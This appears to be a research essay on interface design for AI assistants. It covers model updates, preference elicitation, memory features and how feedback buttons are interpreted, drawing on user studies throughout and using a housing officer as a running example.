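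Bansal and colleagues tested updates with Marvin, the AI system in their assembly-line game. Each player judged 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced new errors, players did worse than with no update, because they had to learn a new pattern. When it only removed errors, they did better.

Ordinary retraining doesn't prevent new errors. The team trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models performed better in every case, but their compatibility with the earlier ones ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. These were not language models, and few routine updates involve such a large increase in data, so the figures don't show how disruptive an update to a chat assistant would be.

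The proposed remedy adds a penalty during training when the new model is wrong about something the old one got right. Developers can adjust the penalty's weight. A moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but a heavy one made the new model less accurate. An alternative that trained the new model to imitate the old one also encouraged it to copy the old model's mistakes.

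### Telling users what has changed

Default permission settings can change too. In March 2026, Claude Code asked before every command by default, but in August Anthropic made automatic review the default on several plans. A user on one of those plans who had learned that nothing ran without her click would then be wrong. Anthropic's blog post announcing the change explained how to choose a different default, which is the most useful thing to tell her, but she may not have read it.

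*Release notes* are a good place for a complete record of changes, which the council's IT department might use. The officer is unlikely to read them, and she wouldn't learn from "improved document understanding" that she should check tables. An *in-context notice*, such as "Since Monday's update, figures from tables need checking", could appear when she opens a report with a table. A *version label*, such as "Updated 3 March", wouldn't show her what had changed, but it would let her connect a run of odd results with the update and see whether a colleague's advice is about the same version.

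Microsoft's guidelines recommend notifying users about changes, but the reasons for preferring one form of notice over another come mainly from reasoning and from evidence about other kinds of message. The permission studies suggest that people will stop reading notices if they see too many, and that the wording should state the consequence. An in-context notice that appears a few times and then goes away seems best for a change that affects what the user should do. A trial could test this by updating a system and measuring whether people who saw the notice changed which outputs they checked.

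Telling users that a limit has disappeared is harder, because they have stopped running into it. If the officer checks the assistant's work on handwritten reports, she will eventually see that it has improved, but if she stopped using it for handwriting last year, she gets no new evidence. She also has a reason not to try again, since a failed attempt wastes her time and she already has a method that works. The compatibility score won't reveal the problem, because it counts only cases the old version got right.

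The supplier can do the retesting for the officer. Bansal and colleagues, in their list of questions about agents, note that users may need to be told again when an agent's capabilities change. A product that records the requests it couldn't fulfil could notify the people who made them: "In May you asked for a summary that updates itself. You can now schedule one." It should ask the officer's permission to keep that record, because a list of her requests could be sensitive. The message wouldn't reach a colleague who never asked for a self-updating summary because the officer had told him it was impossible, so the product should also show the new feature next to the Summarise button.

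## Helping users work out and state what they want

Suppose the housing officer has found the linked quotations and asks for a summary that uses them. The assistant could list defects by room or by urgency, and write for the landlord or for her manager. She hasn't thought about these choices, and may have no preference until she reads a summary arranged by room and has trouble finding the urgent defects.

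People form many of their preferences while using a system. *DimSteer* (2026), which presents a writing tool, draws on Slovic's argument that people often assemble their preferences on the spot, from the options and trade-offs they encounter. Someone drafting a message may not know she wants it to be less deferential until she sees a control for that. Interface designers call a related principle *recognition over recall*. People find it easier to recognise something they want than to come up with it unaided, as an empty text box requires.

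A user who has not yet seen any outputs has few criteria for judging them. For example, if an assistant asks her to describe her ideal summary before it writes one, she may change her mind as soon as she sees the result.

### Standards that change along the way

*Criteria drift* is the change in a user's standards as they see more outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed it in nine software practitioners trying EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The outputs they graded came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had picked out up to three well-known names in each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each name. Participants had up to 40 minutes to decide what a good output looked like and build checks for it, grading examples with a thumbs up or down as they went.

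Participants could begin by grading outputs, writing criteria themselves or asking for suggested criteria. Only two began by grading, and both found it very useful. One of them picked grading because it seemed to require the least thinking, then discovered rules while grading that weren't in the prompt. A participant who had started with criteria regretted it and thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

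As people graded more outputs, they redefined some criteria and changed which ones they used. Several went back to correct earlier grades. At the end, they rated how well the finished checks matched their grades, giving scores from 1 to 6 out of 7, with an average of 3.8. The mismatch may be partly because a thumbs down from the first five minutes reflected different standards from one in the last five.

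The study had nine volunteers, so it can't show how common drift is. All but one worked on a task the researchers had chosen, and people might have firmer ideas about work they care about. But the officer would probably experience the same drift if she graded 20 summaries in a row.

Because of drift, people need to revise their instructions and examples together. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a system that helps developers of language model applications do this. In one example, a small online community wants a moderation filter to allow its playful slang.

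1. The user writes a policy and a first prompt.
2. The system generates messages that are likely to be ambiguous under that prompt and runs the model on them.
3. When the model gets one wrong, the user marks it and gives a short reason.
4. The system generates a few similar messages for the user to label, which tests how far the reason extends.
5. The labels guide a revision of the prompt and join a growing test set. The user then compares the model's behaviour before and after the revision, with help from a second model that judges the responses using the user's labels.

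The fourth step probably does the most to clarify the user's thinking. A moderator who allows an insult between old friends has to decide whether she would also allow it towards a newcomer, a question she may never have considered.

In a controlled study with 16 people, this process produced more detailed instructions, with explicit boundaries and examples, and larger test sets than a baseline system did. Participants were also more satisfied, and the model's behaviour matched their intentions better. But if a growing test set keeps every label, some will reflect standards the user has since abandoned. A prompt that follows her current wishes will then fail those tests, so she needs an easy way to relabel old cases.

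Drift in what users want also makes their old instructions harder to reuse. *Promptile* (2026) analysed 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and found that preferences were closely tied to the surrounding conversation and changed as it went on, and that some prompts contained no preference worth reusing. For example, "Make it shorter" might be a lasting preference or a comment on one long draft.

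### Prompting in 2023 and now

People who know what they want may still struggle to put it into a prompt. The best-known study of this problem, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023) by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, examined how people without AI expertise try to design prompts and why they fail. Participants tended to try things opportunistically instead of testing them systematically. *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) cites the study as evidence that this approach is inefficient. Ziems and colleagues cite it for a different problem, that users leave out details the model needs. Non-experts also mistook a failed prompt for a limit of the model, which gives a user no reason to reword the request.

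Advice on prompting doesn't necessarily help. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) reports a study in which 16 people asked language-model assistants for help with software. One thought the assistant worked like a search engine. Only two broke their task into steps, as prompting guides usually recommend, and got the output they wanted. Participants called the guidelines they were given "not necessary" because it was quicker to keep trying their own prompts.

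Models have improved a great deal since then. Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners who were building products such as banking chatbots. They said models were often already capable enough, and that it was harder to convey their own organisation's rules and exceptions. One had spent two months just adjusting prompts.

Wording still matters, according to *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of research on prompting. The survey describes prompting as a skill that even experienced users can find hard. Adding detail or refining a request over several rounds can make the output much better.

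The wording of prompts may no longer be the main obstacle. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) reports that people doing professional analysis with a chatbot mostly asked it to summarise or explain their materials and left much of its analytic potential unused, regardless of how well they knew the subject. "Summarise this" is already a clear prompt, so a lesson in prompt writing would not have helped them much.

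### How many unspoken wishes a model can guess

A model could try to fill in what users leave unsaid. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models do this. They used 12,000 WildChat conversations in nine languages, excluding coding and mathematics. A language model read each user's follow-up messages and extracted what the user had wanted from the earlier reply. This produced 34,876 expectations, an average of 2.91 per conversation.

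One user pasted in a CV and a job advertisement and asked for a cover letter, then asked for three paragraphs, a less grandiose tone and more personality. The user found the next draft "a bit too excited" and then asked for a mention of having just returned to America from China, a warmer opening and concrete examples from the CV. After that, the user went back to an earlier version of the letter.

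The researchers gave six models only the opening request from each conversation and had them predict up to ten expectations. For each conversation,

coverage = the user's expectations that match at least one prediction ÷ all the user's expectations.

A separate language model scored the similarity of each prediction to each expectation, and a score of at least 0.8 counted as a match. Coverage was the share of a user's expectations that the predictions matched. Even with ten guesses, the best model's coverage averaged only about 40% of the roughly three things that people went on to ask for. Models were better at predicting wishes about clarity and consistency than wishes that depended on the practical situation.

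The six models were GPT-4o and five small open models, all well behind the best available now, so newer models may do better. Expectations also came from follow-up messages about what the user hadn't got, so the 40% measures coverage only of wishes that an earlier model had missed. Those were presumably harder to guess, which makes the measure harsher than it looks.

Some of the follow-ups about the cover letter probably revealed what the user had in mind from the beginning, such as the wish to mention coming home from China. Li and colleagues treat them all this way, but "too excited" looks more like a reaction to a draft. If the user formed that preference on reading the draft, no model could have predicted it from the request, and the user couldn't have answered a question about it beforehand.

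Training a model to better guess what users expect has helped a little. Researchers added a small module that gives the main model a compressed signal of what the user is likely to expect. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score for meeting users' expectations rose from 2.17 to 2.37 for one small model and from 2.39 to 2.50 for another.

They didn't test a model that asks the user, but their results suggest that asking is promising for wishes people already have. A single question could have settled whether to mention the return from China. Shankar's team made a more direct comparison, though of checks on outputs rather than the outputs themselves. They compared SPADE, an earlier tool that worked out its own criteria, with EvalGen, which used criteria that a person had confirmed.

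| | Criteria guessed (SPADE) | Criteria confirmed by a person (EvalGen) |
|---|---|---|
| **Notes from doctor–patient calls** | | |
| Number of checks | 5 | 3 |
| Bad outputs caught | 33% | 33% |
| Good outputs wrongly rejected | 10% | 10% |
| **Product descriptions** | | |
| Number of checks | 9 | 4 |
| Bad outputs caught | 49% | 73% |
| Good outputs wrongly rejected | 39% | 39% |

Asking about criteria helped a lot with product descriptions but saved only two checks with the medical notes. The person confirming the criteria was a member of the research team, and the tools chose their checks by different methods, so some of the difference may not be due to asking.

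### Questions, examples and drafts

Clarifying questions take time to answer, and yes-or-no questions can be quicker to answer than open ones. *ProCompNav* (2026) describes an agent that searches for a particular object when the user's request could fit several. In one test, 20 people took a median of 2.69 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question and 9.25 seconds to answer an open one. All 20 preferred the yes-or-no version. In another test, 14 of 20 preferred to get the questions in a batch instead of one at a time.

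A question is worth asking if

time to answer < chance that a guess is wrong × time lost to a wrong draft.

Suppose the housing officer loses 60 seconds whenever the assistant writes a wrong draft. If the assistant has a 40% chance of guessing what she wants, she loses an average of 0.6 × 60 = 36 seconds when it guesses, and answering either a yes-or-no question or an open one takes much less time. If it has a 90% chance, she loses an average of 6 seconds, so a yes-or-no question is still worth asking but an open one isn't. This assumes that she knows the answer, as people usually do when they are looking for an object. A question like "Should this sound firmer?" is harder to answer without seeing the letter.

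*Sample prompts* and other suggestions help people who don't know where to start. In Shankar's study, eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, and one said the suggestions helped with writer's block. Another was unhappy to get seven criteria, but deleted some and found that the rest covered everything. These suggestions were for one specific task, and a general-purpose assistant has less information about what the user is doing when it displays its opening examples.

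*Structured fields* remind users of choices they might forget to mention. *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that people type a request and then refine it with a panel of goals, styles, tones and formats. The officer's panel might include a "Reader" field with options for the landlord, her manager and a court. The paper cites the success of similar panels on restaurant and airline booking sites. That is weak evidence for writing tasks, because someone booking a table has only a few choices and already understands them. Lee and Kahng's 16-person study is better evidence that structure can help people specify something complicated, though their system includes much more than fields.

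With *several contrasting outputs*, the officer could compare a summary arranged by room with one arranged by urgency. This should make her less likely to settle on the first draft and polish it, a risk Subramonyam and colleagues warn about. But the outputs have to differ in a way that matters. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which language models from different families all gave one of the same two answers when asked for a metaphor for time. Pressing "Try again" three times may therefore produce three very similar drafts. *DimSteer* instead discovers stylistic dimensions automatically and presents them as controls. Its designers wanted to know whether people would recognise preferences they hadn't named, which is a much better test than whether they can work the sliders.

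Previews let people react before the system has done all the work. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) followed three people through six or seven sessions each as an AI generated interfaces for their own tasks, such as planning a pastry course. Several of their preferences about how the system should consult them had settled by the second session, but their preferences about how finished a preview should be took longer. One person's changed in the fifth session and another's in the seventh, because whether they wanted to respond to a rough sketch depended on what it represented. Three people are too few to support a general rule, but their experience suggests a single setting for "rough" or "detailed" previews would often be wrong.

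A plan is also a kind of preview, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual actions. The officer could likewise check an outline of headings in a few seconds, and would notice then if the urgent defects were on page nine.

### Stating the same need again and again

A user may know what she needs, state it clearly and still have to repeat it the next day. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) studied eight blind or low-vision people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice with Video, which OpenAI released in December 2024. The user points a phone camera at something and talks to the assistant about it. Participants compared spice bottles, searched a room for an umbrella and looked for a sheltered bench outdoors.

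The assistant repeatedly assumed that blind participants could see. It asked one person to read a label and told another to check a sign or ask someone nearby. Participants learned to explain that they were blind, and they had to do so in each conversation. Even then, the assistant usually kept giving instructions that only a sighted person could follow. One man, who began by saying that he was blind and in an unfamiliar room, said in frustration, "I want it to tell me what to do to help it help me."

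He couldn't tell which facts about himself would be useful because he didn't know what the assistant could do with them. Other participants had the same difficulty with live descriptions. They asked the assistant to speak up when it saw the umbrella or an obstacle, and it said it would, but it described the scene only in reply to a question. When one participant said he suspected this, it still said it could describe things as he moved the camera. Another asked 18 times whether it could see the umbrella. The product couldn't do what they wanted, so better wording would not have helped any of them.

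Chang and colleagues recommend letting people record details of their vision and their preferences for information once, as professional services that connect blind people with sighted helpers already do. This would save users from repeating themselves only if the assistant acts on the record, and in this study it often failed to act on what someone had told it a minute earlier. The product may have improved since, and a study of eight people in two-hour sessions can't show how well it works in everyday life. The study also found that a warning not to use the feature for live navigation appeared only briefly on the screen, and that screen readers couldn't read it out.

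### The case against the open text box

Some researchers blame the text box for many of these difficulties. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) contrasts it with menus and buttons, which let people learn a program by trying things they can see and undo. It cites studies in which, without lasting visual cues, users struggled to discover what smart speakers and other conversational systems could do.

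Ghosh and colleagues also object that a chatbot usually gives a single answer that seems complete, whereas a search engine lists several sources. Users can't see which perspectives the chatbot's answer left out. They can ask for alternatives or challenge the answer, but this takes skill, and the polite question-and-answer format doesn't suggest that they should. The position paper argues against chatbots but doesn't test whether other interfaces would serve people better.

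The best argument against fixed controls is that they would hide abilities no designer foresaw. The officer might want an inspection report turned into questions for a phone call with a tenant who speaks little English. She can type that request, but a designer is very unlikely to have made a button for it. If the screen showed her six buttons and no text box, she might reasonably conclude that the assistant can do only six things.

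This strongly supports keeping the text box but only weakly supports leaving it empty. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* disputes the idea that designers can offer a general chat and leave people to ask for the help they need. Users of such a chat have to recognise what matters, break the task down and word useful requests, which is much of the work they wanted help with.

A product can keep the text box and add controls beside it, as the control-panel proposal does. The controls could also adapt to each user, but *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* warns that an interface driven by what people request may leave out important parts of a job. If the officer only asks for summaries, the interface will offer her more ways to summarise. The paper instead suggests using knowledge of the profession to choose what to show. Someone who knows housing inspections might add "Compare with the last inspection",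 even if no one had requested it. This suits a product built for housing officers, but the maker of a general assistant can't do it for every job.

### When help changes the answer

Examples and defaults can shape the preferences they are supposed to reveal. If the officer's panel opens with "Arrange by room" already selected, she may leave it that way, and the supplier may conclude that housing officers like summaries arranged by room.

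People do leave defaults alone, even bad ones. For each criterion, EvalGen recommended checking outputs with ordinary code or with a language model. Occasionally, it recommended something silly, such as having a language model count words. Shankar's participants were experienced developers who would have known better, but they usually kept the recommendation anyway. They were more willing to change the criteria, removing some of the suggested ones and adding one or two of their own. Perhaps people are more likely to accept defaults for details than for things they care about.

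Eight participants said that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, but this finding is harder to interpret. The suggestions may have put into words what these participants already wanted, or they may have introduced wishes that the participants then took for their own. Only two participants had graded any outputs before they saw the suggestions, so most had little to compare them with.

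An experiment can measure steering by changing the default at random:

steering = share who choose A when A is the default − share who choose A when B is the default.

Suppose 80% of officers arrange their summaries by urgency when that is preselected, and 45% do so when "by room" is preselected. The default has then changed the choice of 35% of them. This result would not show which group had chosen well. If Slovic is right, some officers had no preference for the default to distort. The researchers could then show everyone both kinds of summary and let them switch. Officers who keep their choice after seeing the alternative give much better evidence of what they want than officers who never saw it.

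The length of a suggestion may also matter. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which suggestions of about a sentence preserved people's control over their writing better than document-length replies did. A user can easily reject a single sentence but has to work through all of a four-page draft to find and change what they disagree with.

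Designers can reduce steering without removing suggestions. They can leave a field blank where no option is clearly better, vary the order of examples, and include a "none of these" option. They can also let people see a few different outputs before suggesting criteria. Some of Shankar's participants wished they had looked at outputs first. In the officer's case, the assistant could show her the first page of two summaries, one arranged by room and one by urgency, without marking either as recommended.

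## Showing which user actions teach which preferences

The housing officer likes a summary arranged by urgency and wants the next one to look the same. She could press thumbs-up, save an instruction, change a setting, or carry on working and hope the assistant repeats the format. Each of these is a preference signal, but the controls seldom show whether it will change the current answer, the answers she gets later, or a future model that other people will use.

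The table gives the usual reach of each signal, though products differ.

| Action | This answer | Her later answers | A future model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Usually no change | Only if the product keeps her ratings and uses them | Possibly, if the company trains on ratings |
| Try again | Replaces it | Only if the product counts this as a complaint | Possibly |
| Edit a draft | Changes it | Only if the product compares her version with its own | Possibly |
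| Skip or stop | Ends it | Often in music and video feeds, less clearly in assistants | Possibly |
| Save an instruction | Usually no change | Yes, until she removes it | Not directly |
| Mention a fact that the product stores in memory | Possibly | Yes, while the memory lasts | Not directly |
| Change a setting | Usually no change | Yes | No, unless the setting controls training |

Ratings are especially easy to misunderstand. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said on their help pages that they could keep the whole conversation around a rating and use it for training. OpenAI added that this applied even to users who had opted out of training. If the officer presses thumbs-down because she wants a shorter summary the next day, her rating may help train a model released next year, but the next day's summary may still be eleven pages long.

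When a product has memory, users may teach it something without meaning to. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) analysed 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that only 4.64% followed a direct command from the user. The system extracted the rest from ordinary conversation. As of about February 2026, OpenAI told users in its Memory FAQ that they were in control of what ChatGPT remembered and could teach it something new "by simply saying it".

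The FAQ's wording is loose enough to cover both cases, though the paper describes a striking discrepancy. Someone who mentions a nut allergy while asking for a recipe has said it, but she may not know that she was also setting a lasting preference.

### What people think memory does

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought the memory lasted only as long as the conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. A third group thought the system selects or summarises what people tell it and stores the result separately, which is close to how this kind of memory works. Many said they didn't know how it worked, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

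These beliefs affect what people do. Some users start a new chat to "reset" an assistant that is stuck on a bad instruction. This works if the instruction exists only in the old chat, but not if the product has saved it as a memory that carries over to the new one. Another user may withhold a fact that would have improved her answers because she expects her words to end up in a public model. Zhang and colleagues' participants were few and young, so the study is evidence that these beliefs exist, but not of how common they are.

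Stored memories can also include explanations that the user never gave. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examines whether ChatGPT's memories follow from what people said. In one example, the memory records both a behaviour (the user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice) and a reason for it (limited access to doctors and financial constraints). If the reason is wrong, it could affect answers about health for as long as the memory is stored.

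*What should AI forget?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which users were often surprised by what a system had kept and uncomfortable when its inferences misrepresented them. Users also often misunderstood what deleting data does. For example, deleting a conversation may not delete a memory the product saved from it.

### What a thumbs-down is evidence of

A system that learns from behaviour needs some assumption about why people act as they do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, express many such assumptions in one formula. They wrote it for robots, and treat each human action as a choice among options that the person makes, roughly, to get what she wants:

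P(c* | r, C) = exp(β × E[r(ξ)] for ξ drawn from ψ(c*)) ÷ the sum, over every c in C, of exp(β × E[r(ξ)] for ξ drawn from ψ(c))

The symbols have these meanings:

- **C** is the set of options the system assumes the person had, **c*** is the one she chose, and **c** stands for each option in turn.
- **ξ** is a *trajectory*, a sequence of things the system might do. For the officer's assistant, it could be the next summary it writes.
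- **r** is the *reward function*, which gives each trajectory a number for how much the person values it. The system doesn't know r and is trying to infer it.
- **ψ** is the *grounding function*, which translates an option, such as pressing a button, into the trajectories it stands for.
- **E** is the average over those trajectories, if there are several.
- **β** measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best.
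- **P** is a probability, the bar means "given", and **exp** is the exponential function.

After seeing a choice, the system updates its belief about what she wants:

P(r | c*) = P(c* | r, C) × P(r) ÷ Z.

Here P(r) is its belief beforehand, and Z scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the officer gets a summary and can press thumbs-down or do nothing. The system considers two complaints, "too long" and "wrong tone", equally likely. It assumes that pressing means "make the next one shorter". If length is her complaint, it values that change at 1.39. If tone is her complaint, it assumes that a shorter summary would only lose useful detail, and values the change at −1.39. Doing nothing is worth 0. With β at 1, the assumed chance of a press is

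exp(1.39) ÷ (exp(1.39) + exp(0)) ≈ 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

if the summary is too long, and 20% if the tone is wrong. When she presses, the system concludes that the chance of "too long" is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

But perhaps people who find a summary too long mostly just stop reading, while a rude one makes them reach for the button. If they really press in 30% of "too long" cases and 60% of "wrong tone" cases, the right figure is

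(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 33%.

The system would shorten the next summary for everyone who pressed, even though two thirds of them had objected to the tone. More presses make this error worse. If a user presses on three summaries with the same fault, the system's probability that they are too long rises to 98%, while the correct probability falls to 11%. Raising β from 1 to 2 would also increase the system's probability after the first press from 80% to 94%, without any new evidence.

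The system can also be wrong about which options C contains. Jeon and colleagues point out this risk for implicit options, which nobody observes directly. When the officer asked for a plain summary without knowing about linked quotations, C contained only that option for her, so she would choose it with probability 1 whatever she preferred.

Under Jeon and colleagues' interpretation of punishment, a thumbs-down means the person would have preferred what she expected to what she got. Ratings therefore depend on what the user thinks the system can do. She may give a good static summary a thumbs-down because she expected it to update live, or give a poor one a thumbs-up because she expected very little.

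An edit usually contains more information than a rating, because the user has chosen one change out of many possible ones. A comparison shows the user's preferences only about the ways its options differ. In one of Jeon and colleagues' illustrations, a person picks between two robot routes that both reach the goal, one of them across a rug. The choice teaches the robot about the rug but not the goal. Likewise, if the officer picks one of two summaries that both have linked quotations, the assistant does not learn whether she wants quotations.

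The formula is useful because it separates the assumptions that a product's designers somehow have to make about which options the user had, what she thought each would do, and how carefully she chose. It doesn't describe what any particular chatbot does with a button press.

### People who teach robots

Robotics researchers have noticed that people give feedback a meaning the designer didn't intend. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006), people trained a simulated robot with a reward signal meant for judging its past actions, but they also used the signal to encourage what they wanted it to do next. The researchers then changed the robot so that people could guide its next action, and it learned significantly better on several measures. In related work, they had the simulated robot look at the objects it was considering before it acted, which let people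 see when it was uncertain and needed guidance.

The alternative is to teach users how to teach the system. *Eliciting Good Teaching from Humans for Machine Learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) found that people often don't choose the most useful sequence of examples on their own. Instructions based on teaching algorithms or rules of thumb substantially improved their teaching in three kinds of problem.

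The officer could benefit from the same kind of help. If her assistant learns from examples, it could suggest that she show it two similar summaries, one acceptable and one not, instead of ten she likes. But teaching was the assigned task in these experiments, and the officer, whose job is inspecting housing, is unlikely to follow a plan for teaching her software.

### Buttons that do less than people expect

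Video and music services offered feedback buttons long before AI assistants did, and researchers have tested what those buttons do. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a report from the non-profit Mozilla Foundation, describes a randomised experiment on YouTube's controls. More than 22,000 volunteers used a browser tool that let them reject videos. The researchers counted a later YouTube recommendation as "bad" if it was similar to a video the person had rejected.

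"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted YouTube recommendations and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, according to the summary page for Mozilla's study *Does this button work?*. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" prevented 11%. Participants described using trial and error, and one felt that negative feedback made things worse.

Mozilla concluded that the buttons don't work. According to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, a YouTube spokeswoman replied that the buttons "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because that could create echo chambers. She also said Mozilla had not accounted for how YouTube's systems work.

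Mozilla and YouTube may both be partly right. If "Not interested" means "not this video", a similar video next week is not a malfunction, and Mozilla tested the button for something YouTube says it never promised. But a user who rejects a video about a medical emergency probably wants to avoid similar videos too, and she can't tell from the words "Not interested" that they may still appear. "Don't recommend channel" did best in the test, and its label also makes clear that it applies to the whole channel.

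Many people don't know that such controls exist. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and found that 44% were unaware of the "Not interested" button. Of those who knew about it, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. They rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5, higher than Mozilla's result would suggest, perhaps because they judged it by whether the rejected video went away. YouTube may have changed its controls since either study.

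### When users play to the algorithm

Users who have a theory about what a system learns can act on it, and their behaviour then no longer directly reflects what they like. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the results of 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them.

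Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and gave the rest no information. The songs in both sessions were actually random. Separately, half the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the study was about the general population's taste.

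Participants told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have put up with a less enjoyable session to train the system.

The group told about listening time gave three fewer ratings than the group told nothing, although its instructions didn't mention ratings. This suggests that participants adjusted ideas they already had about how such systems learn, rather than simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

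In a survey afterwards, one participant described giving a thumbs-up to a song they hated in order to get more punk music. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones. People also used private browsing or separate accounts, and one worried about a friend searching for music on their phone. About 47% reported behaving strategically on real services, but that figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and the share varied between them with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

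The press rates in the formula depend on what people believe the button does. A company that changes its algorithm, or just its description of the algorithm, may therefore change what its old data mean. Cen and colleagues give the example of a new algorithm that gets more likes. Users might like its suggestions, or they might be pressing the button more to steer it away from bad ones. The experiment didn't test whether gaming gets people better recommendations. At the very least, it takes attention, and they miss songs they would have enjoyed.

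### Steering a feed in plain language

Language models let people describe a feed instead of training it through clicks. Researchers have tested this on Bluesky, a social network where users can build their own feeds. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a system that turns a written description into a feed its user can edit. In a study of 15 people over several weeks, the system strengthened their sense of agency and helped them express nuanced preferences. It also took more effort than an ordinary feed, and people expected the feed to match their goals faithfully.

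Users' descriptions of what they want can leave out as much as their clicks do. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe a feed they wanted. In half of the experiment, a language model then interviewed participants about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and what made a post useful or unwelcome. The other participants got similar written instructions and revised their descriptions themselves.

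After the interview, 48% of people preferred the new feed to the one from their first description, 23% were neutral and 29% preferred the original. Preferences split almost evenly among people who revised their descriptions without an interview, so the questions seem to have helped, not just the second attempt. They helped most when the original description had left out a person's specific or unusual wishes. A product should still save the old version, since 29% of people preferred it.

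*PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) compared clicks and words more directly. Ten people tried three versions of a feed tool. The simplest had buttons on each post for seeing more or less similar content. The middle version added filters, requests in plain language and a visible list of stored preferences. The fullest also explained why each post appeared, showed how each rule affected the feed and let people return to an earlier state.

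Like the officer's thumbs-down, a button records a reaction but not the reason for it. With the buttons alone, the system wrongly inferred why seven of the ten people had reacted to a post. One person marked a post down because its source wasn't credible, not because of its topic. Another wanted announcements of academic papers, but the system inferred an interest in neuroscience and cognition.

In the fuller versions, a language model turned a written request into proposed rules, and none took effect until the user accepted it. The designers also required a closer match for rules that exclude a topic than for rules that include one, because users can see unwanted posts and correct the system but never find out about posts it wrongly excluded.

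Several of the ten participants found a simpler version more demanding than one with more controls. They said their trust depended on whether they could see a change take effect and fix a mistake. But all ten used the simplest version first, and most had a technical background, so people in general might find a long list of rules more tiring.

### Explain, show or guess

A product can reduce misunderstandings by explaining an action's effect before the user takes it, by showing afterwards what it inferred, or by inferring preferences more accurately. For the officer, each might work as follows.

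| Remedy | What she would see | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explain beforehand | Buttons for "Too long" and "Wrong tone", with a choice of "This report" or "All my summaries" | She picks the wrong button, or avoids one because of its side effects |
| Show the inference afterwards | "Saved: you prefer summaries under two pages. Keep, change or remove?" | She accepts without reading, or her list of preferences goes out of date |
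| Infer without asking | Nothing, except that the next summary is different | The system gets her motive wrong and she can't tell why its answers have changed |

Explaining an effect beforehand makes the system's assumptions more accurate, because it tells people what the button means. It doesn't have to work perfectly. Suppose people press in 30% of "too long" cases and 60% of "wrong tone" cases, as before, but now have two labelled buttons and choose the right one 90% of the time. When someone presses "Too long", the chance that length is really the problem is

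(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.27 ÷ 0.33 = 82%,

compared with 33% for the single thumbs-down.

Explaining how a system learns also shows people how to game it. But some of the gaming that Cen and colleagues heard about looks like a workaround for a missing control. A listener who enjoys one song by an artist but doesn't want twenty more has no way to tell the system, so she withholds her like. A choice between "this song" and "more like this" would let her like the song without asking for similar ones.

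The explanation also has to be true. Participants in the music experiment responded to one sentence about an algorithm that didn't affect the songs they heard in the session. A company could therefore get more clicks from its users with a promise it didn't keep, and they might not notice for a long time.

Showing users afterwards what the system inferred is better suited to preferences that designers didn't think to make a button for, and it lets users catch mistakes that a clear label can't prevent. Research cited in *What should AI forget?* found that people judged a chatbot with memory more favourably if they could see what it remembered, and less favourably if they couldn't. That finding is about people's impressions and doesn't show whether they correct errors.

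The main drawback is what Goyal and colleagues call *preference debt*, the later work of cleaning up stored rules that no longer match what the user wants. Quick reactions take little effort, and each can create a stored rule. If the product asks the officer to approve every rule, the officer will probably start approving them without reading, as people do with agents' permission requests. It might be better for the product to mention a stored preference when it first affects an answer, such as "Shortened because you asked for this on Tuesday", with a link to undo it.

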